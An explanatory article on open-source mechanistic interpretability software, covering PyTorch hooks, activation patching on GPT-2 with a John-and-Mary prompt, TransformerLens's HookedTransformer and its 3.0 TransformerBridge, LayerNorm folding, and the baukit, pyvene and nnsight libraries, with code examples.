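# Open-source tools and shared infrastructure for mechanistic interpretability

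## What interpretability software has to do

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by reading its internal values and changing them to see what happens. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers who run these models usually need only the output text, so standard code discards the millions of intermediate numbers it computes. Interpretability researchers need to read those numbers at known places in the model and edit them while it runs.

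### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers, networks that take a piece of text and score every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). People often practice on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it runs on a laptop. The model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *GPT-2*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers use to load models.

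A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A space before a word changes its token: "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text but 18435 after a space, and an experimenter who forgets this will measure the wrong token. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Modular's *Transformer block*, a page from a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, sets out what one layer does. It normalises a copy of the stream, passes the copy through attention and adds the result back; then it does the same with an MLP. If x is the stream that enters the layer:

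x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, and for every position, each head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights sum to 1 and determine how much the head copies from each position. The table of these weights is called the head's attention pattern. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers.

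After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

An activation is any value the network computes between its input and its output. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) observe in *NNsight and NDIF* that research on activations follows one pattern, in which the researcher's code runs between the steps of the model's own code. The researcher's code can read an activation, overwrite it, or compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. In their example, setting three MLP values to 10 at the last token makes Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". A single example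 is weak evidence, so the software also has to repeat the operation over many prompts.

### Reading and zeroing with a hook

PyTorch, the framework behind most of this work, builds a network out of nested parts called modules. A whole layer is a module, and so is the MLP inside it. A hook is user code that the framework calls when a chosen module runs. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes forward hooks, which run while the network computes its output, and backward hooks, which run while PyTorch computes gradients. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that PyTorch runs the module, then calls each forward hook with the module's output. If a hook returns a value, that value replaces the output in the rest of the model's computation; otherwise, the output is unchanged.

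The prompt "When John and Mary met, John gave money to" has ten tokens, counting the comma. The sensible next word is "Mary". This code reads the residual stream after the sixth layer, which has index 5 because Python counts from zero:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForCausalLM

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
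clean = tok("When John and Mary met, John gave money to",
            return_tensors="pt")
saved = {}

def stream(output):              # some versions return a tuple
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved["resid"] = stream(output).detach().clone()

handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(read)
with torch.no_grad():
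    clean_logits = model(**clean).logits
handle.remove()
print(saved["resid"].shape)      # torch.Size([1, 10, 768])
```

The shape means one prompt, ten positions and 768 numbers at each, and it is the same after every layer. For reading alone, Transformers has a built-in option that returns the stream after each layer. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* shows that the library itself now uses forward hooks to collect these values. Changing a value still takes a hook of one's own:

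```python
def rewrap(output, new):
    return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new

def zero(module, inputs, output):
    return rewrap(output, torch.zeros_like(stream(output)))
```

Registering `zero` on the sixth layer wipes out the whole stream, so nothing about the prompt reaches the seventh layer and the model gives the same output for every ten-token text. Registering the same function on `model.transformer.h[5].mlp` removes only what that MLP would have added, which is a more useful experiment. Researchers call this zero ablation. Its weakness is that zero is an arbitrary value that the later layers may never have received in training. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average activation over a dataset slightly more principled, but in most situations they recommend a value from another prompt.

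### Activation patching by hand

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to test whether it carries the information that matters. The literature also calls it interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is the one above, and the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary met, Mary gave money to", for which the sensible answer is "John". Only the seventh token differs. The clean run has already saved its activations, so what remains is to run the corrupted prompt with one clean row pasted in:

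```python
corrupt = tok("When John and Mary met, Mary gave money to",
              return_tensors="pt")

def patch(module, inputs, output):
    new = stream(output).clone()
    new[:, 6] = saved["resid"][:, 6]      # the seventh token's row
    return rewrap(output, new)

mary, john = tok(" Mary").input_ids[0], tok(" John").input_ids[0]

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

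with torch.no_grad():
    corrupt_logits = model(**corrupt).logits
    handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(patch)
    patched_logits = model(**corrupt).logits
    handle.remove()
```

The measure is the logit difference, LD: the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" at the last position. Researchers often rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

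R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

In an invented example where the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run +1.5, R = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Some results follow from the architecture alone, so they are good tests of the code. The two prompts share their first six tokens, and attention reaches only backwards, so patching any of the first six positions has no effect at any layer. Patching the seventh position before the first layer gives exactly R = 1, because it turns the corrupted input into the clean one. After the last layer, patching the seventh position has no effect, and patching the tenth gives R = 1. The researcher runs the experiment to find where, between the first and last layers, the information leaves the seventh position and arrives at the tenth. Copying all ten rows at once can't show this, because it gives R = 1 at every layer. The short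 sample in *The Hook System*, a manual page for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, copies the whole stream. This is fine for teaching syntax, and the page points readers to a separate module for systematic sweeps.

A sweep over 12 layers and ten positions takes 120 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Patching each attention head separately raises that to 1,440. Attribution patching needs far fewer runs because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation a as (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂LD/∂a, where LD is the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this effect for every activation in the model, but the method assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation.

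The logit difference is a more consistent measure than the probability of "Mary" because each layer adds its output to the stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. A component that pushes towards "Mary" therefore gets about the same credit whatever the other components do. With probabilities, Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can mean a rise of 1 percentage point or of 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores components that favour names in general. It can be badly misleading, though, because the corrupted run strongly favours "John". A patch that merely damages the model will flatten the scores and raise the difference, which looks like a partial success. Checking the two logits separately catches this.

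The direction of the copy matters too. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run, known as noising, tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the answer depends on two heads that must both carry the right name, denoising either head alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If one head is enough and the other is a spare, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. The two-head case shows that an unchanged output doesn't always mean the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, says it does. Spare heads are also a problem in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues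 in which backup components made up for about 70% of what an ablation had removed.

### Why bare hooks become a burden

The code above works on only one family of models. GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.layers`. Dumas (2025) notes this difference in *nnterp* and argues for a common naming scheme. Without one, a researcher who wants to check a finding on five architectures has to learn a different set of names for each.

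Return values cause worse trouble because the errors can be silent. Some layers return a tuple whose first item is the residual stream, others return the stream itself, and the convention can change between versions. In version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers began returning plain tensors instead of tuples, and Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the old version uses `output[0]` to unpack the tuple. On a tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch, with shape [10, 768]. Indexing that with `[:, 6]`, which used to pick the seventh token, now picks the seventh of the 768 numbers at every token. Python raises no error, and the experiment produces a plausible plot of the wrong values.

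Hooks also stay in place until someone removes them. If the model call crashes before `handle.remove()`, the hook keeps altering every later run in the session. TransformerLens automatically removes temporary hooks attached through its own run functions, but its manual warns that hooks added by hand stay active in later runs.

Hooks cannot capture some activations, because a hook receives only what enters and leaves a module. The attention pattern, for example, is computed inside one. The plain "eager" implementation computes the pattern as a full table of weights, which the attention module can return. Fused attention kernels, which do the whole calculation in one optimised GPU operation, work through the table piece by piece and never store it. This saves memory, since the table grows with the square of the text length, from 100 entries per head for ten tokens to 100 million for ten thousand.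 Anyone who wants the pattern must therefore switch to the slower eager code. The GPT-2 code in vLLM, an inference engine (software built to run a trained model quickly for many requests), passes inputs to the attention operation and gets back only the mixed result.

### Some further terms

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. On GPT-2 small's residual stream, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property needs 769 parameters, one weight per dimension and a constant. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

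Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations during a run to shift its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtract one average from the other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that the dictionary entries, called latents, will match something a person would recognise, which single numbers in the residual stream rarely do.

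An open-weight model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, is one whose parameters anyone can download. Every operation described so far works on such a model, given enough hardware. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial services of this kind give no access to activations or gradients, so outside researchers cannot attach hooks to the model.

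The infrastructure that has grown up around these needs comes in several layers:

- model access, meaning libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight that name the activations and manage the interventions
- large-scale execution, for models that do not fit on one machine
- dictionaries, both the trained SAEs that groups release and the software for training new ones
- interfaces for browsing latents, attention patterns and circuits
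- test models, some of which come with their training data and with checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training
- benchmarks for comparing one interpretability method with another

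## TransformerLens and the rewriting of models to expose activations

TransformerLens versions 1 and 2 avoided the problems of bare hooks by running models in the library's own transformer, a class called HookedTransformer, instead of the original model code. The library copies a model's published weights into this class, and the researcher experiments on the copy.

### From Garcon to TransformerLens

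Neel Nanda, who wrote the library, took the interface from a tool he had used at Anthropic. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool worked. A researcher started a server that held a model, connected to it from a notebook and could attach a function to any of a list of named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The function received the tensor (the array of numbers) at that point and could save it or return a replacement. Anthropic's interpretability team came to use Garcon for essentially all its work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because the interface was the same for every model.

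Garcon depended on Anthropic's own model code and servers, so outsiders could copy only the idea. Nanda left Anthropic and tried independent research. In the TransformerLens README, he recalls getting extremely frustrated with open-source tools, which were good for running and training models but offered very little for reverse-engineering them. *Awesome*, Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, dates the TransformerLens repository to 26 August 2022.

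Garcon saved only the activations that a researcher asked for, because the full set from a large model would be an enormous amount of data. TransformerLens saves all of them by default, because Nanda wrote it for people running a small model in a Colab notebook, who can usually store the full set.

### A named hook point at every step

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the class reference, there is a HookPoint on "every interesting activation". A HookPoint is a small PyTorch module that returns its input unchanged. It does no computation, but since PyTorch can attach a hook to any module, a HookPoint in the middle of the attention calculation makes the attention pattern as easy to reach as a layer's output. These are some of the hook points in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, with their shapes for one prompt of n tokens:

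| Hook point | Activation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | residual stream entering the layer | [1, n, 768] |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | queries, the vectors each head uses to decide where to attend | [1, n, 12, 64] |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | attention pattern of each head | [1, 12, n, n] |
| `blocks.5.mlp.hook_post` | MLP neurons after the nonlinear function | [1, n, 3072] |
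| `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | residual stream leaving the layer | [1, n, 768] |

The names and the weight layout are the same for every model the class supports. Hugging Face stores the query, key and value weights of a GPT-2 layer in one 768 × 2,304 matrix. The loader splits it into three 12 × 768 × 64 arrays, with one slice per head. Llama's weights are stored differently, but the loader converts them to the same layout, so a script that compares heads by their weights runs on both models.

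With these names, the patching experiment with John and Mary takes only a few lines:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
clean = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary met, John gave money to")
corrupt = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary met, Mary gave money to")

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(activation, hook):
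    activation[:, 7] = cache[hook.name][:, 7]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_post", patch)],
)
```

`run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits with an ActivationCache, which works like a dictionary with hook-point names as keys. The cache also has methods that split the residual stream into what each layer or head added. `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of hook-point names and functions, attaches the functions for a single run and then removes them. Each function receives the activation and the HookPoint it came from, so the same `patch` works at any layer if the user changes the name in the last line.

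The seventh token of the prompt has index 7 here, not 6, because `to_tokens` puts a beginning-of-text token in front. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 with one. But attention heads often attend to the first position when there is nothing to copy, and they lose information about the token there, so TransformerLens adds the extra token by default. Anyone who tokenizes a fragment from the middle of a prompt has to turn this off, or every position will be shifted by one.

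Caching every activation takes a lot of memory for long texts. At GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens, the attention patterns alone come to 12 × 12 × 1,024² numbers, or about 151 million. They take up about 600 MB at the default 32-bit precision, and the cache also holds the scores before the softmax, which take up the same amount. Users can limit what `run_with_cache` keeps by filtering activations by name. The library also leaves out some values unless the user asks for them, such as the vector that each head separately adds to the residual stream. Keeping 12 of these per layer takes 12 times the memory of their sum.

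Since the library runs its own loop over the layers, it can also start at a later layer. A user who has saved the residual stream after the sixth layer can edit it, pass it back with `start_at_layer=6` and compute only the last six layers. This option reduces the 120-run patching sweep over layers and positions from 1,440 layer computations to 660.

### Rewriting the weights

HookedTransformer also changes the weights as it loads them, unless the user turns this off. The changes leave the model's predictions alone and make its parts easier to read. They matter most for direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. If the step from the stream to the logits were linear, a researcher could split the logit for "Mary" exactly into one contribution from each component. LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2,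 gets in the way. For a stream vector x it computes:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / √(mean((x − mean(x))²) + ε)

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

The learned vectors γ and β have one entry per dimension, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A linear layer with weights W and bias b always follows, and the two can be merged:

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag γ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

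Here diag γ is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is a linear layer acting directly on x̂, with new weights and a new bias, and rewriting the layer this way is called LayerNorm folding. For a two-dimensional stream with γ = (2, 0.5), β = (1, 0), W = (3, 4) and b = 1, the new weights are (3 × 2, 4 × 0.5) = (6, 2), and the new bias is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 = 4. If x̂ = (1, −1), the original computation gives γ ⊙ x̂ + β = (3, −0.5), then 3 × 3 + 4 × (−0.5) + 1 = 8. The folded layer gives the same result, 6 − 2 + 4 = 8.

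The folded weights show that this unit depends three times as much on its first input as on its second. The original weights, 3 for the first and 4 for the second, make the second look more important. The same problem applies to the unembedding matrix. TransformerLens has a function that returns the direction in the residual stream that raises a given token's logit, and its documentation warns that without folding the result will be misleading and may be wrong.

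Folding does not remove the nonlinear division by the standard deviation. But the standard deviation is a single number at each position, and researchers usually fix it at the value it took in the run they are studying. The logit then splits into a sum.

Since x̂ always has mean zero, adding a constant to all of a unit's weights doesn't change its output. Folding therefore also subtracts the mean from the weights that read the stream. In the example, (6, 2) becomes (2, −2), and the output for x̂ = (1, −1) is still 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.

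A similar argument applies to the weights that write to the stream. Adding the same number c to every entry of x raises the mean by c, so x − mean(x) stays the same and LayerNorm(x + c) = LayerNorm(x). Anything a component adds equally to all 768 entries therefore has no effect on later layers. TransformerLens removes it in advance by subtracting the mean from each vector that the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs can write. The size of a component's output and the similarity between two outputs become more meaningful, because neither now includes a direction that has no effect. The gain is modest, since this removes only one dimension out of 768.

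Llama and most other recent open-weight models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and never subtracts the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Centring the weights would change what a model with RMSNorm computes. For example, centring x = (3, 1) gives (1, −1). Ignoring γ and ε, LayerNorm turns both vectors into (1, −1), but RMSNorm turns the first into about (1.34, 0.45) and the second into (1, −1). Folding γ still works, and RMSNorm has no β. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should therefore switch off bias folding and centring when they fold an RMSNorm.

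Even with LayerNorm, centring is exact only if every layer normalises the stream before reading it. In the Ettin decoders, a family of small models from Johns Hopkins University, the first attention layer reads the stream without normalising it, according to a commit note in TransformerLens' code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. The developers disabled both folding and centring for that family after measuring the effect on its 17-million-parameter model.

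The loader centres the unembedding for a different reason. It subtracts the average row from every row of the matrix, which lowers all the logits at a position by the same amount c. The softmax is unchanged because the factor e⁻ᶜ cancels:

exp(zᵢ − c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − c) = e⁻ᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (e⁻ᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Subtracting the mean changes logits of (5, 3, 1) to (2, 0, −2), and both sets give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Without this step, a component that raises every logit by 3 appears to strongly support the right answer, even though it has no effect on the prediction. Experiments that measure a logit difference don't have this problem, because the constant cancels.

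A last default step concerns the bias b_V that a head adds to its values, the vectors it copies between positions. A head's attention weights A sum to 1 at each position, so the bias comes through unchanged however the head attends:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ + b_V

Each attention head's value bias adds a constant to the head's output, regardless of what the head attended to. The TransformerLens loader moves these biases into a single bias for the layer, so each head's output contains only what the head copied.

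These changes preserve the model's predictions but alter many of its activations. A probe trained on the raw residual stream may not fit the centred one. Other software can also repeat a step that the loader has already done. Tuned Lens, a library that shows a model's best guess at each layer, applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False` to avoid applying γ and β twice.

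### The cost of a second implementation

HookedTransformer had to contain a branch for every way its models differ. For example, the version 2 source, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, chooses between four types of final normalisation layer and has an extra setting for models whose last normalisation differs from the others. To add a new architecture, a contributor had to add the missing parts, write a converter for the weights, and check that the copy gave the same logits as the original.

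Adding a model to TransformerLens took long enough that support fell behind. Meyer talked with users soon after taking over as maintainer in 2024, and *TransformerLens 2.0* reports that missing models were among their most common complaints. Many people didn't know how to add one. Contributors also struggled to match Hugging Face's logits, and automated tests were of limited help with families like Llama, whose smallest model then had 7 billion parameters. Some errors surfaced only after release. For example, version 2.15.1 fixed how the library computed Llama's position information, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*.

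Meyer listed three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that would let outsiders publish their own support for a model, and a configuration system that shared more code between architectures. He thought it very likely that none of these would be the right one, but the project later built the wrapper.

### Version 3.0 and TransformerBridge

Larson (2026) announced TransformerBridge in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026, after more than a year of work. The new class keeps Hugging Face's model and runs Hugging Face's code. An adapter for each architecture maps the library's names for the model's parts to Hugging Face's names. For GPT-2, `embed` maps to `transformer.wte`, `blocks` to `transformer.h` and `unembed` to `lm_head`; for Llama, `blocks` maps to `model.layers`. The bridge adds the same kinds of hook points to those parts. According to TransformerLens'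 *Architecture Adapter Specification*, an adapter must also supply configuration values and rules for reshaping the weights, but people writing adapters no longer have to rewrite the model's forward pass.

Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0. Larson puts the number of supported models at 9,000. In an earlier progress report on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, Meyer gave figures of 200 models for version 2 and almost 5,000 for the version 3 beta, which he called hypothetical support. The architecture count is a better guide to how much work the library saves, because any number of fine-tuned models can share one adapter. A supported model also hasn't necessarily been tested. The library's lookup function reports separately whether an adapter covers a model and whether the developers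 have verified it.

For existing projects, the change most likely to cause trouble is that the bridge leaves the weights alone. Its logits and activations match Hugging Face's, and the user has to ask for folding and centring:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()   # fold and centre, as in versions 1 and 2
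logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
```

An old notebook updated without the third statement can still run, because `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. But a direct logit attribution written for folded weights will then use the wrong directions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists direct logit attribution and measurements of the residual stream's size among the analyses that need compatibility mode. The new default is safer for anyone comparing results with code that runs the original model.

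Hook names also changed. The stream entering the first layer, formerly `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old name still works as an alias, and Larson expects the aliases to last through the 3.x releases. Users who want the full set of old names with the raw weights can turn on compatibility mode with `no_processing=True`.

Because the bridge runs Hugging Face's code, it has to use the slower eager version of attention so that hooks can read the attention pattern. It has also lost `start_at_layer`, because Hugging Face's code now controls the loop over the layers. The developers considered altering that code from outside but rejected the idea because the alterations could break with each new version of Transformers. The bridge still supports `stop_at_layer`, but without `start_at_layer` it lacks the shortcut that cut the work of a patching sweep by more than half.

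HookedTransformer still runs in version 3, but the project has deprecated it. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it.

### Releases since April 2026

depscope's *transformer-lens*, an entry in a package index, shows version 3.1.0 and 19,350 downloads a week. The first 3.x updates filled gaps that Larson had listed at launch. At first, the bridge had no option for splitting a model across several GPUs or for changing the maximum text length. By June 2026 it had both, and users could also load checkpoints from the training of models such as Pythia.

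According to the README, TransformerLens covered more than 50 architecture families in June and more than 140 by September, with over 15,000 models. Larson had said in April that he was building a tool to draft adapters with Claude, Anthropic's model, and the repository credits Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a large batch of them. Meyer's plugin idea has also been implemented, and outsiders can now supply adapters from their own packages, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains.

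Many of the newer architectures are not ordinary transformers, and their hook points are less uniform. HyenaDNA, a model of genetic sequences, mixes information between positions with long convolutions instead of attention, so it has no attention patterns to inspect. Its adapter puts hooks on the projections into and out of the convolution, which the original code still runs. In the Laguna coding models, the number of attention heads varies from layer to layer, so the adapter leaves attention to the original code, and the developers have turned off folding.

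The largest models still pose the testing problem that Meyer described in 2024. For several of them, the developers test the adapter on a tiny, randomly initialised model of the same architecture and list the full-size versions as unverified until someone with enough hardware can run them.

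## Libraries that intervene in the original model code

TransformerLens originally reimplemented each model in its own code and began wrapping Hugging Face's code only in version 3. baukit, pyvene and nnsight wrapped the original code from the start. A wrapped model computes exactly what its developers wrote and doesn't need a weight converter for each new architecture, but users have to work with the original module names and return values. The libraries differ mainly in how users describe an intervention.

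### baukit: a hook that removes itself

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and a co-author of nnsight, wrote baukit as a personal kit for trying out ideas in PyTorch. Its main tool for interpretability is `Trace`, a Python context manager. `Trace` attaches a hook at the start of a `with` block and removes it at the end, even if the model call crashes. This is the John-and-Mary patching experiment, with the same `model`, `clean` and `corrupt` as in the hook code earlier:

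```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5") as t:
    clean_logits = model(**clean).logits
row = stream(t.output)[:, 6]

def patch(output):
    new = stream(output).clone()
    new[:, 6] = row
    return rewrap(output, new)

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5", edit_output=patch):
    patched_logits = model(**corrupt).logits
```

The code still needs the helpers `stream` and `rewrap`, because baukit returns whatever the layer returns, whether a tuple or a tensor. `TraceDict` works like `Trace` but takes a list of layers. With `stop=True`, `Trace` ends the run after the traced layer, which saves time when the user only wants to read an early layer.

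### pyvene: interventions as configuration

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, replace the user's hook function with a description of the intervention:

```python
import pyvene as pv

patcher = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}, model=model)

_, patched = patcher(base=corrupt, sources=clean,
                     unit_locations={"sources->base": 6})
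```

pyvene changes the model's run on one prompt, the base, using values from another, the source. It runs the source first and saves the activation, then runs the base and replaces its activation with the saved one. `VanillaIntervention` does this plain replacement. Other built-in types add a vector, collect activations for a probe or set values to zero. Token locations count from zero, so location 3 in "The capital of Spain is" is the fourth token, " Spain", although the paper's comments label it as the third.

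A user can save a pyvene configuration to a file and share it through Hugging Face. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) includes an example that lists the layer, component and type of each intervention, with "PLACEHOLDER" where a vector would go. It omits the prompts and token locations, which the user supplies at run time, so anyone repeating the experiment needs those as well. pyvene also accepts ordinary Python functions as interventions, but it can save only the built-in types.

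pyvene can also train an intervention. Patching a whole row of 768 numbers replaces everything the model has stored at that token. A researcher may want to replace one piece of information, such as which country the prompt is about, without knowing which direction in the stream carries it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns the direction. In the one-dimensional case, with u a vector of length 1, the patched activation is:

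h′ = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) u

The patch replaces the base's value along u with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if h_base = (2, 1), h_source = (0, 3) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the values along u are 2.0 for the base and 2.4 for the source, so the patch adds 0.4u to h_base and gives (2.24, 1.32). To train u, the researcher picks the answer the model should give after the patch. With "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source, that answer is " Rome". Gradient descent then adjusts u over many such pairs to make the chosen answers more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed.

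Wu and colleagues compared DAS with linear probes on Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model. The prompts followed the pattern "Sarah walked because", and the model had to continue with "he" or "she". Because the name comes first, attention can carry its gender to every later position. The probes reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, whereas DAS found a direction that controlled the pronoun in far fewer places. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can score well on activations that play no causal part in the task. The conclusion is sound, but the experiment used only 57 names, and a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any two-way split of 57 points. Perfect accuracy on names held out of training would be more informative.

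Interventions can also build on one another. In one of the paper's examples, pyvene first takes the stream at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and pastes it into a run of "The capital of Italy is". It then takes the stream at the last token of that altered run and pastes it into "The capital of Spain is". If the first patch makes the model look up the language of Italy, the second should bring that answer into the final run, and "Italian" appears among the five highest-scoring tokens. One prompt is weak evidence about the model, but the same experiment with bare hooks would require coordinating three runs.

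Recurrent networks call the same module once per time step, so an ordinary hook fires at every step. pyvene keeps a counter with each hook and acts only at the step the user chose. Such a counter can be written by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. It is also needed when a transformer generates text, because the model then calls every layer once per new token. Wu's tutorial uses this to steer a small model as it writes a story, adding 0.3 times the embedding of "happy" to every MLP output.

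### nnsight's first design: recording a graph

nnsight has no fixed list of intervention types. The user writes ordinary PyTorch statements inside a `with model.trace(...)` block. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, Python did not carry out those statements as it reached them. nnsight had overridden the basic Python operations so that a line like `hidden * 2` added a multiplication to a graph. The model ran only after the block had ended, with the recorded operations inserted between its own.

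Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define this intervention graph precisely. The model is a graph of variable nodes V, which hold values, and apply nodes A, which are operations such as PyTorch modules. The user's code forms a second graph with nodes V′ and A′. Two sets of edges join them:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the user's code, and a setter carries a value back. For example, a graph that doubles the residual stream after the sixth layer needs a getter from that layer's output to a multiplication and a setter from the product to the seventh layer.

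The joined graph must not contain a cycle. A user can't use the tenth layer's output to change the third layer in the same run, because the tenth layer's output already depends on the third. The user can instead save the value in one run and use it in a second. The paper's formal condition is stricter than necessary because it rules out any path from a setter to a value that a getter reads. Taken literally, it would forbid a normal experiment such as zeroing the first layer and saving the output of the sixth, which creates no cycle unless the saved value feeds back into the edit.

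Recording let nnsight store the graph as JSON and send it to another computer that held the model. It also let nnsight check the user's code before the run with "fake" tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no data. But activations did not exist during recording, so an ordinary Python `if` could not branch on their values. In *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, the nnsight team says it also considered an interface like that of Penzai, a Google DeepMind toolkit for JAX models, before choosing `with` blocks.

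### nnsight's current design: a second thread

Current versions run the user's code directly on real tensors. NDIF's *nnsight*, the README for version 0.6.2, explains the mechanism. (NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is the project at Northeastern that develops nnsight and hosts large models.) The patching experiment looks like this in the syntax of version 0.8.4, which NDIF's *nnsight* documents and which came out on 23 November 2026:

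```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
clean = "When John and Mary met, John gave money to"
corrupt = "When John and Mary met, Mary gave money to"

with model.trace(clean):
    row = model.transformer.h[5].output[:, 6].save()

with model.trace(corrupt):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, 6] = row
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

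mary = model.tokenizer(" Mary").input_ids[0]
john = model.tokenizer(" John").input_ids[0]
print(logits[mary] - logits[john])
```

When Python reaches the second `with` line, nnsight captures the block's source code, compiles it and skips the block itself. It then runs the compiled code in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. The thread waits at `model.transformer.h[5].output` because the sixth layer hasn't run yet, and nnsight puts a one-time hook on that layer. The model runs its first six layers, the hook passes the sixth layer's output to the thread, and the model pauses. The thread pastes in the saved row, then waits at the next line for the model's final output. The model continues from the edited stream and finishes, and the thread saves the logits.

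The model and the thread run alternately, so the user must request values in the order in which the model computes them. If the two lines of the second block were swapped, the thread would wait for the final output first. The sixth layer would already have run by the time the thread requested its output, and nnsight would raise an `OutOfOrderError`. The rule also applies within a layer. In GPT-2, code that reads the MLP's output before the attention output of the same layer will fail.

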